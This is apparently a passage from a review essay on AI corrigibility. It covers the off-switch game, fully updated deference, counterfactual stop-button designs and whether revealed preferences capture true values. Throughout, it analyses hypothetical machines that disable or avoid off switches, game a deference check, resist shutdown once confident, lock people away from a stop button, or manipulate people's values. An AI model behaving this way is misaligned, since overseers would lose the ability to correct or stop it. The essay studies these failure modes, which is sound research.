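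The faulty machine can learn from the person's orders, but it takes the risky action whatever they are, because that action looks better than the safe one under every objective it considers. In 5% of games it loses 50, which lowers its average result by 2.5. Earning the maximum of 2 in all the remaining games would add only 1.9, so the average would still be negative.

An off switch doesn't help if the machine decides for itself whether to obey it. If the programmers hard-wire the switch, the person can order the safe action and shut the machine down if it starts on the risky one, which yields 0.9 on average. This protection is lost if the machine finds a way around the situation in which the switch works. Rewarding the machine generously for shutting down doesn't solve this, because a machine without the fault would then shut itself down too. Compensating it for exactly what it expects to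 lose makes it indifferent, so any small benefit from avoiding the switch, such as reusing its parts, would be enough to make the machine avoid it.

Carey also shows how to defeat the check that Milli and colleagues proposed. Suppose the machine can't tell two actions apart, one good and one bad. Whenever the person orders the good one, the machine records the order as one it would have predicted, so it passes the check perfectly. When it then starts acting by itself, it performs the bad one every time, which means it will never shut down if shutting down was the good action.

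The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether treating a shutdown order as evidence about the objective is an advantage or a flaw in these machines. Both views have some merit. A household robot that ignores a toddler's shutdown order is useful, and Carey's examples use invented numbers, which don't show how often such errors occur. But people want an off switch mainly for cases where something has already gone wrong, and a guarantee that requires a correct prior and a correct reward function doesn't cover those cases. Carey therefore recommends a small, separate shutdown module that can override everything else and is simple enough for programmers to verify. The machine would still need a reason to leave the module alone, and Carey doesn't give one.

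### What the machine knows and the person doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In its main example, a person wants to delete some files and the machine writes code to do it. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and the machine knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

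| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the machine always asks first, a person with version 1.0 should refuse and a person with version 2.0 should agree, which yields 1 on average. The machine does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. This yields 1.75 on average, the most the two can achieve without talking. So even a machine that fully shares the objective of a perfectly rational person acts without asking half the time. In half of those cases, the person would have stopped it if they had known the code was legacy.

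The problem goes away if the machine can tell the person which type of code it has written. The person then runs the code only when the two match, for an average of 2, and the machine can always ask. Garber and colleagues prove that this holds generally if the machine can report everything it has observed. But they also prove that letting it report more, though not everything, sometimes makes it defer less.

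Giving the person more information can have the same effect. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the machine asks about both types of code if the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If the person sees the whole number, the machine asks about only one type, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. This is because the person can infer the type of code from the request when the machine asks about only one type, and a person who knows the exact version can make better use of that information.

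Nobody is worse off on average in these examples, since the machine bypasses the person only when that raises their shared payoff. Bypassing the person becomes dangerous if the payoffs leave out something the person cares about, because the person can no longer object. Garber and colleagues don't know how often such situations arise in practice. Their results give designers a good reason to have machines explain what they know before asking for a decision, but an AI system that has read a million documents can't pass on everything in them.

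### Listening is not the same as deferring

Asking also takes people's time. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022), Freedman and Gleave show that small changes to the off-switch game, such as adding a penalty for feedback, can remove the incentive to defer. In the example with stakes of 10, the advantage of waiting for a faultless person is 10(1 − p), which is 4 when the machine is 60% sure but only 0.1 when it is 99% sure. At 99%, even slight annoyance at the interruption outweighs the benefit of asking.

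Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add a stage in which the person first tells the machine some of their preferences, such as how much butter they like in a risotto. The machine learns from these messages, then decides whether to make a new recipe or defer to the person by asking first. If the person sometimes misjudges close calls, the machine defers only if it is uncertain about their tastes, and even then not always. In 1,000 simulations, a machine that kept only its single best estimate never deferred, while machines that kept a probability distribution sometimes did. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid models that don't represent uncertainty. They count any failure to defer as disabling the switch, which is too strong, since a machine can cook without asking and not disable the switch.

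The person may be unable to rank some options, perhaps because two recipes taste almost the same or because one is tastier and the other healthier. If the person can't taste the difference, deferring has a set of possible payoffs instead of a single one. The machine's decision to defer can then depend on whether it requires the worst of these payoffs to beat the alternatives or only the best.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses a hotel booking to distinguish deferring from learning. A machine treats every value from −10 to 90 as equally likely to be what a hotel is worth to Alice. Booking without asking yields 40 on average. Asking first yields 40.5 on average if her answer is always right, but less than 40 if it is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time. The threshold is so low because a mistaken refusal loses 45 on average, while a correct one avoids an average loss of only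 5.

Suppose her answers are wrong 2% of the time. The machine then does worse by deferring, but it loses nothing by listening to her answer if it can still book the hotel after she says no. Information is never harmful on average to a machine that maximises expected value and updates its beliefs correctly, so it has a reason to listen, but not necessarily to obey. A machine whose decision rule gives extra weight to bad outcomes may not even listen, because such rules can favour avoiding evidence that might mislead.

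Neth's most serious objection is that once people can make mistakes, deference depends on the machine's prior over objectives. That prior may be as hard to get right as the objective itself, which the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to write down. Suppose the action worth +10 or −10 is really good with probability 0.6, but the machine's prior puts that probability at 0.99. If the person errs 5% of the time, the machine expects 9.8 from acting and 9.4 from waiting, so it acts. It gets 2 on average, when waiting would have yielded 5.5.

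### After the machine has learned all it can

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the machine can learn about the objective only from the person's decision about the switch. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, develops this into a general objection.

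Suppose the machine can block the switch, study the person for a week and find out for certain whether the action is good. It then earns 6, more than the 6 − 10e it would get by deferring to anyone who ever makes mistakes. If it can foresee that it will learn the objective, it has a reason to prevent a shutdown now, while it is still unsure. Once no further evidence could change its beliefs, it behaves as if it had a single fixed objective, the average of those it still considers possible. It would then resist attempts to change that objective, just like the coffee machine.

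Arbital explains why it is hard to prevent this by making the machine believe that it can never learn the objective. The machine defers only because it thinks that what people do depends on the true objective, and if that is so, it can learn the objective by watching them.

Defenders of assistance games reply that a machine which has learned everything about what a person wants *should* stop deferring, because unless its model is wrong, it should have no errors left to correct. It also has good reason not to rush its learning. If it expects to act for a billion years, the first thousand are only a millionth of that time. Arbital accepts a version of this reply. If designers knew how to write a prior that reliably led to people's true values, they could let the machine improve itself without limiting its speed.

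So the two sides mostly disagree about whether the model will be right. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only what that colour is. It might ask people about colours, but no answer could make it give up on the paperclips. This is the same problem as in the shady route example, with far higher stakes. Even a machine that does consider the true objective may learn the wrong one if its model of how people decide is wrong.

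The objection is right that uncertainty can't replace a correct model. People most need to correct a machine that is confident and wrong, but that machine has the least reason to let them. The reply applies only if designers have already given the machine a correct model, which is the hard part.

Uncertainty can still be useful despite this objection. In the example, blocking the switch gains the machine only 10e, or 0.1 if the person errs 1% of the time. If the person's dislike of losing control outweighs that gain, a machine that knows this and serves their objective will leave the switch alone. The gain is larger if the machine can achieve far more than people can without it, or can learn much more by staying on. So uncertainty probably gives the most protection while a machine still depends on people for information and can't do much without them, which is also a good time for designers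 to look for errors in its model.

Other proposals try to keep the machine deferring after its uncertainty is gone. One, which the next section covers, bases a stop button on what people would hypothetically have wanted. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single reward function can make a machine meet all five standard requirements for corrigibility in every environment of a certain kind, which includes a shutdown action and a way for the machine to tamper with its own reward. Nayebi instead gives the machine five utility functions in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the switch available, telling the truth, having little impact on the world, and doing the task itself. A machine built this way would defer even when it was certain. In the example with stakes of 10, people who err more than 40% of the time would be better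 off if the machine simply acted, but it would still defer to them.

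## Can a machine be trained to serve whatever values a person might have had?

A machine judged by whether a person gets what they want can do well by giving it to them or by talking them into wanting something easier. One proposal tries to make such persuasion worthless by training the machine on simulated people whose values the designers set. It comes from *Stop button* (2021), a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous author tailcalled, and from the author's comments under the post.

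### Setting values from outside

The general version begins with a distribution A of objectives that the machine should be able to serve. The designers draw an objective v from A, make a simulated person hold it, let the machine act, and score the result by v. Over many draws, the machine's score is

$$U = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim A}\big[\, v \mid \mathrm{do}(H = v) \,\big]$$

where H is the model of the person's preferences. The "do" means that somebody sets H to v from outside, which is different from observing that H equals v. A falling barometer is evidence of rain, but pushing the needle down by hand tells us nothing about the weather. Similarly, if we observe that someone wants stir-fry, the cause may be that the machine spent the afternoon praising stir-fry. If we set the wish ourselves, nothing the machine did can have caused it.

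Suppose a machine cooks dinner for people who want either pizza or stir-fry, with equal probability. The dish they want is worth 1 to them, and a wrong or burned dish is worth 0. The machine always makes pizza successfully but burns stir-fry 40% of the time. If it cooks what people ask for, it averages 0.8. If it talks everyone into wanting pizza and serves that, it scores 1 when designers judge it by what people want at the end of the evening. Under the formula, half of the simulated people still want stir-fry whatever the machine tells them, so it averages 0.5 if it persuades people to want pizza and still averages 0.8 if it cooks what they ask for.

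In this approach, the designers start with the objective, so they know the right answer in every run, and training selects machines that respond to that objective. Bayesian inference is instead used to estimate an objective from a real person's choices, and nobody can check whether the estimate is right.

The machine still has to infer v from what the simulated person says and does. The highest-scoring policy does this as Bayes' rule would, with A as the prior and the simulated person's behaviour as the likelihood. The proposal therefore needs a model of the person as much as any other method does, and it puts that model in the simulator. If none of the simulated people procrastinate, the trained machine will misinterpret Alice's failure to write her paper. The machine's conduct could otherwise change someone's mind, but the intervention cuts that connection during scoring, so the objective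 stays fixed, as in an assistance game.

### A stop button with two branches

The post itself is about something much simpler than values. Let B mean that the stop button gets pressed and the machine shuts down soon afterwards, within a minute, say. Let V be whatever objective the machine had originally, which may be unsafe. The machine then maximises

$$U = B_s + V_f$$

where B<sub>s</sub> is the value of B if somebody tries to press the button, and V<sub>f</sub> is the value of V if nobody does. An outside intervention fixes the attempt in both branches. In effect, the machine is permanently unsure whether it should stop, and treats people's attempts to press the button as information about this that it can't influence.

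Suppose both terms run from 0 to 1, and the machine compares four plans:

| Plan | B<sub>s</sub> | V<sub>f</sub> | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally and leave the button within reach | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.85 |
| Lock the button away | 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Press the button itself at once | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Watch people closely and press the button when they want it pressed | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.89 |

Locking the button away hardly helps in the second branch, where nobody tries to press it and the only risk is an accidental bump. Frightening people into pressing the button, or charming them into not pressing it, doesn't help in either branch. The last plan is best because someone hurrying to the button might trip. tailcalled admits that the machine would probably build an elaborate system to monitor people for any wish to stop it, but doesn't think this is a terrible problem.

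These results depend on the scale of V, a concern that a commenter on the post also raised. If V is worth a thousand times as much, locking the button away gains 10 by preventing accidents and loses 0.95, so the machine locks it away.

A worse flaw is that the button stops only this machine. In one of the post's scenarios, the machine shuts down on request but the drones it built go on to kill everyone, and both terms are still high. tailcalled thinks fixing this would require a measure of the machine's total impact on the world. The machine also has no reason to please people in order to avoid being stopped, since it assumes that its behaviour doesn't affect whether they try.

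### Earlier designs

Stuart Armstrong had worked on a related idea for years. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A clever AI would take control of the detonator or the guard, so Armstrong looked for a way to make it indifferent to the explosion. Machines that learn values create a similar problem. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, explains that a machine's current values give it a reason to manipulate the process that will choose its future ones.

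The design in Armstrong's *Proper value learning through indifference* (2014) pays the machine for changing its values. Suppose a donor gives £10 a day to one charity and thinks money given to a second charity does a tenth as much good. The donor loses nothing by switching to the second charity if someone else gives the first one £9. When the machine's objective changes from v to w, it likewise receives a constant

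$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid v \to v] - \mathbb{E}[w \mid v \to w]$$

which is what it would have achieved by keeping v, minus what it expects to achieve with w. If these are 10 and 7, it receives 3, so it expects 10 either way. If it prepares for the change by making w easier to satisfy, and now expects 9 from it, the payment falls to 1. It gains nothing by encouraging the change, preventing it or preparing for it.

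Such a machine also has no incentive to preserve the learning process, as *Learning values versus indifference* acknowledges. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* gives the example of a machine that wouldn't repair its broken off switch. The B<sub>s</sub> term is an improvement here, because a broken button lowers it. According to tailcalled, the main difference is that Armstrong's designs vary the machine's values, while the new one varies the person's behaviour or values. tailcalled also thought that changing a machine's objective while it runs would probably cause bugs.

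One of the methods in Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, comes closer. In their example, a robot at a concert is meant to give wristbands only to adults. It later earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink it serves to anyone else. Human inspectors check only 1% of its decisions, so the robot gives everyone a wristband. The remedy is to base the reward on whether the customer *would* have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identity cards. Half the customers are adults and appearances are right two thirds of the time, so serving someone who looks too young is now worth 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 on average, and the robot stops doing it. But Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that this reward depends on a hypothetical event, so the method doesn't suit cases where people need actual control over the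 machine.

The closest forerunner is probably Taylor (2016), *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, which intervenes on the button. On rare occasions a hidden mechanism either jams the button or presses it, and the machine cares only about those occasions, when pushing the button has no effect. So it has no reason to press the button or guard it. But Taylor found two failures:

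- The machine acts as if people's wish to press the button had nothing to do with whether the button goes down, so anyone with ordinary beliefs can win bets against it.
- It prepares for a world where the button has jammed and people reach for bombs instead, perhaps by manipulating them beforehand.

Intervening on the person seems to solve the second problem, because someone who doesn't want to stop the machine has no use for bombs, but it doesn't solve the first. A later design, *a shutdown problem proposal*, goes back to intervening on the button. The machine has two parts that must agree on every action. One part assumes that the button stays unpressed, and the other assumes that it is pressed. One aim of the design is that any machines this machine creates will obey the button too.

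### A wish that the machine caused

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, raised the main objection in the comments on *Stop button*. Suppose the machine starts preparing to kill everyone because V happens to require it, and people see this and rush to the button. Their wish to press it was caused by the machine's own conduct, not by an outside intervention. So the machine could conclude that this isn't the kind of wish it is supposed to respect, and lock the doors to keep people from the button.

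tailcalled replied that the machine has no way of sensing interventions. During training, the simulation would play its plans forward, alarming parts included, and then make people want to stop it. A machine that locked the doors would score badly in those runs, even though people there seemed to have good reasons for their wish. And if people are already trying to press the button, an intervention that makes them try changes nothing.

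Soares answered that the real world differs from every training run in a way a capable machine would notice. In reality, people's wish to stop the machine depends on what it does, which is never the case in training, and the machine could find this out by scaring them a little. Its good behaviour in training would not guarantee good behaviour in this new situation. tailcalled objected that training would never reward the machine for believing it could influence the wish, and that a neural network could learn an exception for this one subject. Soares replied that evolution never rewarded people for inventing condoms either, but gave them general reasoning skills that they used to invent them. Similarly, he argued, a machine good enough at physics to run a factory would find it very odd that one human wish had no physical causes.

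They also disagreed about timing. tailcalled had suggested that a training run might start with people who don't want to stop the machine and later make them want to. Soares pointed out that a machine expecting this change would treat early requests to shut down as meaningless and resist them. tailcalled then changed the definition so that the first branch covers every run in which somebody ever tries to press the button, and the second covers the rest.

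After several more rounds, Soares restated the idea in a form that couldn't be refuted with half a minute's thought. The machine is certain that its conduct doesn't affect how much people want to stop it. It aims to shut down if that desire ever passes a fixed level, and to pursue V otherwise. Such a machine has no incentive to hide its goals from people. Soares thought the core of the idea was good, but was uncomfortable with a machine that acts on a false belief. For example, if someone offered it $100,000 to do something very dangerous on condition that nobody tries to stop it, it would think the danger has no effect on its chances of collecting the money.

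### From a button to a dinner

A month later, tailcalled largely conceded the point in *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* (2021), at least for anything more complicated than a button. The post's example is a machine that orders food for a meetup. In training, the designers secretly pick a food, the simulated guests talk about wanting it at random moments, and the machine gets a reward if the guests receive it. The machine therefore learns to treat what guests say as evidence of a fixed inner preference.

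Real guests object *after* the machine suggests something they dislike. One such objection could be a coincidence. But suppose an objection follows a suggestion by chance in one training case out of ten. Six in a row would then occur about once in a million cases, so a machine that decides after six that guests are reacting to it loses almost nothing in training. At real meetups, it would soon reach six. It would then conclude that the guests' remarks come from its suggestions and not from the secret food, and it would no longer have a reason to follow them.

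A stop button avoids most of this because it needs only one bit of information. The machine shuts down at the first sign that someone wants it to, even if they later change their mind, so it gets very little evidence that people are reacting to it. A machine under continuous guidance keeps getting more of that evidence.

tailcalled considered several repairs and found none that worked at scale. Scoring the machine by its worst case would probably make it prepare for bizarre guests. More realistic simulated guests would have to react to the machine, which gives it back its influence over them. A third option is to let the simulated guests react to the machine's current policy, but ignore those reactions when working out how to improve it. tailcalled worried that this could make the machine worse, or have it switch back and forth between policies forever.

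### How much of this has anyone tried?

tailcalled doubted the general formula from the start. The comment that proposed it called it "very dubious" that human values can be inferred from behaviour, and questioned whether such values exist at all. tailcalled was much more comfortable intervening on something concrete, like an attempt to press a button, because the results are easier to predict. This is a serious problem for the formula, since to set H = v in a simulator, someone has to know how a person with the values v would behave. For a button, that means knowing roughly how people walk up to a button and press it. Even there, tailcalled warned that the simulated attempts have to cover the ways people really behave, or the machine might respond only to some unnatural gesture.

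The case for the stop button consists of arguments, imagined scenarios and a sketch of how training might work. The sketch uses one model for the physical world and another for people, connected only through people's bodies, so that designers could replace the model of people without changing the model of the world. When a commenter said the description was too vague to implement, tailcalled suggested a gridworld in which the simulated person gets a reward or a penalty for pressing the button. Neither post reports an experiment. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove theorems about their methods, but their concert robot is a worked example on paper. Whether a trained machine would detect that real people react to it, and what it would then do, is therefore still a matter of argument.

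### What counts as manipulation?

The formula removes the reward for changing someone's values, but it doesn't define manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann offer a definition in an appendix to their paper on Occam's razor. They divide a person into an objective R and a planner, and say a machine *overrides* the objective if it puts the person in a situation where the person's own choices lead to high regret, as measured by R.

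Suppose someone values an evening with friends at 5 and an evening on a gambling app at 1. After a month of clever advertisements, they choose the app every night. Each evening on the app has a regret of 4 under their original objective, so the advertisements overrode that objective. This conclusion holds only if the advertisements left the objective unchanged, which can't be determined from the person's behaviour.

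Advertising can be worthwhile for a machine even if the machine is almost certain that advertisements don't change what the person really wants. Suppose it gives a probability of only 1% that they do, but it could instil a craving worth 1,000 an evening to satisfy. Advertising then has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1, or about 11, compared with 5 for leaving the person alone. Scoring the machine by a fixed v removes this incentive, because the new craving never counts towards the score.

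Holding the person's values fixed still leaves the machine free to influence their choices. If someone often chooses badly by their own objective, a machine scored by that objective does better by deciding for them or by turning them into a perfect planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the "darker side" of Milli and colleagues' case against blind obedience. Armstrong and Mindermann's own definition wouldn't rule it out, because the person's regret goes down. The definition may even count against a machine that leaves people to make their ordinary mistakes, since it has no natural zero point and people who aren't made fully rational are also left with regret. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that it lacks any notion of mental integrity or self-determination.

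## Are the values that choices reveal the ones that matter?

A machine could work out exactly which objective explains a person's choices and still serve that person badly, because people sometimes choose things they would be better off without. Whether this is possible depends on what a preference is. One view is that a preference is only a pattern in what someone chooses, and the other is that it is a state of mind for which choices are fallible evidence.

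The first view goes back to Samuelson's hope of freeing economics from the notion of utility. Its modern defenders, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, include the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who hold that standard economics "does not address mental processes", and Ken Binmore, who denies that preferences cause choices. The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends the second view. He argues that many choices depend on beliefs, so someone's choice of university course doesn't show what they want unless we also know what they expect the course to lead to. People also have preferences about things they can't choose, such as winning a particular prize in a lottery.

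The first view, that preferences are just patterns of choice, may be enough for an economist to predict how much bread a town will buy. It is much less useful to a machine meant to help someone, because it implies that nothing the person does can be a mistake. The Boltzmann model is already based on the second view, since it assumes that people have an objective and sometimes choose against it.

### The guest who leaves the last apple

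The economist Amartya Sen questioned whether choices show a stable pattern. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of his example, Erna is at a dinner and may take a piece of fruit from a basket. If the basket holds a single apple, she politely takes nothing. If it holds an apple and an orange, she takes the apple. Adding an orange she doesn't want reverses her choice between the apple and nothing.

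No fixed values for "apple" and "nothing" can explain this. Under the Boltzmann formula, the ratio between the probabilities of two options depends only on the values of those two options. So if Erna leaves the last apple nine times out of ten, the formula predicts that she will still choose "nothing" nine times as often as the apple when the basket also holds an orange.

Describing the options more fully can remove this inconsistency. Taking the last piece of fruit is a different act from taking an apple when an orange remains, and a machine that distinguishes the two will find Erna's choices consistent. But it needs information about table manners to draw this distinction. If it is free to draw any distinction, no behaviour will ever look inconsistent, and it ends up with Armstrong and Mindermann's person who always does exactly what they want.

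An option can also carry information. A visitor who would rather stay for tea than go home may leave if the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The visitor likes tea as much as before but has learned something about the host.

### Bob's cigarettes

Bob has smoked for years, and would go on smoking even if there were a treatment that worked for everyone. Perhaps he is in denial about the damage to his health, or thinks he would start again whatever he did. The theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour across a very wide range of hypothetical situations. Yet most people would expect a helpful machine not to offer him cigarettes at random moments. Their knowledge of addiction leads them to think that he is addicted and doesn't really value smoking.

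In the earlier example of 99 days of boring work, the wrong theory failed as soon as a shortcut to the goal appeared. Bob's case is worse because changing his circumstances may never expose the mistake. The two theories make different predictions about hypothetical Bobs with different minds, such as one who has no craving or one who believes his doctor. Even if the machine could predict what each of them would do, someone would still have to decide whose wishes count. For example, a Bob who had never smoked wouldn't miss cigarettes, but he also wouldn't miss the friends that the real Bob made on smoking breaks.

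Bob's behaviour does not show whether his craving or his considered wish to stop smoking reflects his true preference. One could consistently hold that he prefers to smoke and is wrong about his own preferences when he says he wants to stop, but his behaviour supports the opposite view at least as well.

Another suggestion is to give more weight to choices that people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period. This seems sensible for many decisions, though a smoker in denial could reflect for a month without overcoming it.

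False beliefs are somewhat easier to deal with. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, considers a smoker who thinks that smoking hardly affects health and wouldn't smoke otherwise. The paper writes the value of an outcome o as

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where r(o) is what the outcome is worth to the person in itself, and the impact is how much the person thinks it changes the expected value of some other outcome x<sub>i</sub>. Suppose the pleasure of smoking is worth 2 and a serious illness −20. A smoker who thinks that smoking raises the risk of illness by one percentage point values it at 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. If it really raises the risk by 30 points, the value with correct beliefs is 2 − 6 = −4.

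De Font-Reaulx leaves open which of these two values a machine should serve. In practice, the machine could often avoid the question by telling the smoker the facts. If the smoker then stops, the two values no longer conflict. Telling Bob the facts would help only if denial is his only problem, since information doesn't remove a craving.

### What the dieter orders and what the dieter wants

Some people would prefer not to have an option that they would choose if it were available. Milli gives the example of a dieter choosing between two restaurants that are identical except that one serves no dessert. The dieter knows the chocolate cake will be hard to resist, and picks the restaurant without it.

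Milli analyses this with a model that Gul and Pesendorfer published in 2001. Each dish x has a *commitment utility* c(x), which is what it is worth to the person when they face no temptation, and a *temptation utility* t(x). At the table, the person orders the dish with the highest sum of the two. The value of a whole menu A, judged beforehand, is

$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[c(x) + t(x)] \;-\; \max_{x \in A}\, t(x)$$

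The second term is a penalty for the most tempting dish on the menu, and it applies even if the person resists. Suppose salad has a commitment utility of 5 and a temptation utility of 0, and cake has 2 of each. The person orders the salad, since its total of 5 is more than the cake's 4. But the menu is worth only 5 − 2 = 3, compared with 5 for a menu that has just the salad, because resisting the cake takes effort.

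If the cake's temptation rises to 4, the person gives in. The table compares this dieter with a second person, who would like to eat cake and feels tempted by salad:

| | The dieter | The second person |
|---|---|---|
| Salad: commitment, temptation | 5, 0 | 2, 3 |
| Cake: commitment, temptation | 2, 4 | 5, 1 |
| Order when both are on the menu | Cake (6 against 5) | Cake (6 against 5) |
| Value of a menu with only salad | 5 | 2 |
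| Value of a menu with both | 2 | 3 |
| Value of a menu with only cake | 2 | 5 |

Two people can order the same dish from every menu even though one wants a restaurant without cake and the other wants a restaurant without salad. Milli proves that for any record of what someone consumes, there is another person in the model with the same record and exactly the opposite ranking of what they would commit to. (The construction in the thesis has a sign error, but the theorem is correct.) We can therefore infer essentially nothing about which menus someone wants from what they eat.

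This resembles the sign flip in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, but here asking people to compare menus offers a practical remedy. Ten dishes make 1,023 possible menus, but a menu's value depends only on the dish the person would order and the most tempting dish, so there are at most 100 different cases to sort. For n dishes, the number of questions grows as n² log n, or as n log n if an approximate ranking is enough.

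This model comes from two of the leading defenders of the view that preferences are just choices. They can accept it because the dieter's wish to avoid temptation also shows up in a choice, the choice of restaurant. So even on their view, a machine that records only what people consume misses the evidence in choices like that one.

The remedy works only for people who foresee temptation, which the naive person at the donut shop does not. The model also assumes that the earlier, calmer judgement is the one to serve, but that isn't always right. A person who plans to spend Sunday working and gives in to a friend's invitation may be glad afterwards.

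Removing an option can also have side effects. *Grabbing The Forbidden Fruit* (Ghersengorin, 2025) models people who want an option's substitutes more once the option is unavailable. For example, a dieter in a restaurant without dessert might order the sweetest drink on the list. An observer can detect this effect from choices that reverse when options disappear, but a machine that hides dessert from someone should allow for the effect beforehand.

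Online platforms face the dieter's problem on a huge scale, because they see what people click on but rarely what those people would have wanted to see. Milli tried a partial solution on Twitter with data from millions of users. Milli assumed that one rare signal, such as clicking "don't show me this", is strong evidence of what a user values, and used it to learn how much likes, replies and other actions reveal. This assumes much less than treating every click as a rational choice. Milli had no independent measure of what users valued, so the check on the results was qualitative.

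### Wanting without liking

Temptation is one example of a wider gap between what people pursue and what they enjoy. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) cites research by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge showing that wanting and liking involve distinct processes in the brain. Wanting is close to appetite or craving, and liking is close to how good something tastes. Some interventions suppress one without affecting the other.

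Wanting and liking can occur separately in rats. Rats normally dislike very salty water and avoid it. When they are short of salt, they both want and like it, but they start wanting it before they have tasted it in that condition. A machine that watched them approach the water would learn that they wanted it, but not whether they would like it.

People can also fail to act on a preference they clearly have. In one experiment, children could point at a tray of five treats or a tray of two, knowing that they would get the tray they *didn't* point at. Three-year-olds often pointed at the larger tray anyway and so received two treats. Sotala observes that they would not have wanted a machine to conclude that they preferred fewer treats.

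Sotala suggests that a machine should mainly serve values that involve liking, because wanting without liking seems closer to an unwanted compulsion. He offers this as a preliminary conjecture. It fits Bob's case well if he no longer enjoys his cigarettes, but it fits other cases badly. For example, someone who nurses a dying parent may not like any of it and would still be appalled if a machine arranged for them to stop.

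### Can economists remove the mistakes?

Economists have the same problem when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. In the 2000s, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious rule, under which option x counts as better than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the circumstances. If the choice depends on circumstances, the rule doesn't rank the two options. It wouldn't rank taking the apple against leaving it for Erna, because she sometimes does one and sometimes the other.

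The rule alone can't help Bob, who always chooses to smoke. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow the economist to discard choices where there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood their options. Their example is an American in London who looks left, sees no cars and steps in front of one coming from the right, which nobody would take as evidence that the American wants to be run over. Evidence about attention, memory or learning can justify discarding such a choice, but most of it has to come from outside the record of choices.

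Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin keep the mistaken choices and try to learn from them. Suppose a fair coin has landed on tails five times in a row, and a gambler would rather have $9 if the next toss is heads than $10 if it is tails. If the gambler cares only about money, they must think the probability of heads is above 10/19, or about 0.53. That belief is false, so the choice was a mistake and the gambler would be better off with the other bet. This inference assumes that nobody prefers heads for its own sake. That is very plausible, but it is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann proved a machine needs.

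Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to the whole project, which they call *preference purification*. They argue that it assumes there is a perfectly rational agent inside each person, trapped in a shell of psychological error, and tries to find out what that agent wants. Psychology has found no such agent. Suppose a diner takes cake when the cafeteria displays it first and fruit when it doesn't. Even if the diner had perfect information, attention and self-control, the display might still affect how appealing the cake seemed. The change in choice would then not be an error, and there would be no hidden preference to recover.

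Their objection is convincing for the cafeteria but much less so for the pedestrian in London, who would agree at once that stepping out was a mistake. The gambler would probably agree too, after a lesson on probability. So purifying preferences seems sound when the person would accept the correction on learning some fact. When no fact would settle the matter, as with the display and perhaps with Bob's craving, any "true preference" a machine reported would be made up.

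### The reasons behind a preference

A person's preferences show which options they favour but not why, and the reasons matter when circumstances change. Sotala describes how American law once held that landowners controlled everything above their land, up to an indefinite height. After aeroplanes arrived, Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision, since otherwise every long flight would have exposed the operator to countless lawsuits for trespass. A machine with data only on people's preference for landownership to extend upwards couldn't have inferred that they would accept a limit, because it would also have needed information about the rule's purpose.

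De Font-Reaulx argues that such reasons let a machine infer values from other values. Almost nobody has had the chance to show by their behaviour that they don't want a scorpion in their bedroom, but anyone can infer it from how people care about their health. If catching flu is worth −10 to someone who thinks a vaccine would cut their risk from 30% to 10%, the same formula as before gives the vaccine a value of 2 to them. If they learn that they are already immune, its value drops to zero. A machine that had recorded only that they like vaccines would miss this change and keep booking appointments for them.

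De Font-Reaulx's proposal is a good answer to the worry that human values are too varied to learn one at a time. De Font-Reaulx argues that researchers have neglected the structure of values because they use simple utility functions. This criticism is only partly fair to inverse reinforcement learning, because a Markov decision process already separates rewards from action-values. It applies better to methods that assign a score directly to each choice. The proposal also requires the machine to know the person's beliefs and most basic values, and de Font-Reaulx tests it only on imagined examples.

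Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further and argue that satisfying preferences is the wrong goal for most AI systems. They give several reasons:

- People construct many preferences on the spot from their reasons and values, so there may be no complete set of preferences waiting for a machine to discover it.
- Some values are *incommensurable*, meaning that a person has no common scale for them.
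- The theory of rational choice asks only that preferences be consistent, so it can't say which preferences are acceptable.

Suppose someone can't decide between a better job abroad and staying near their parents. An extra €100 a year for the job wouldn't settle the choice, though it would if the two options were exactly equal in value to them. The person therefore isn't indifferent, and no single number for each option describes their state of mind. A machine that fits a reward function to their final choice will assign them an exchange rate between salary and family that they don't have.

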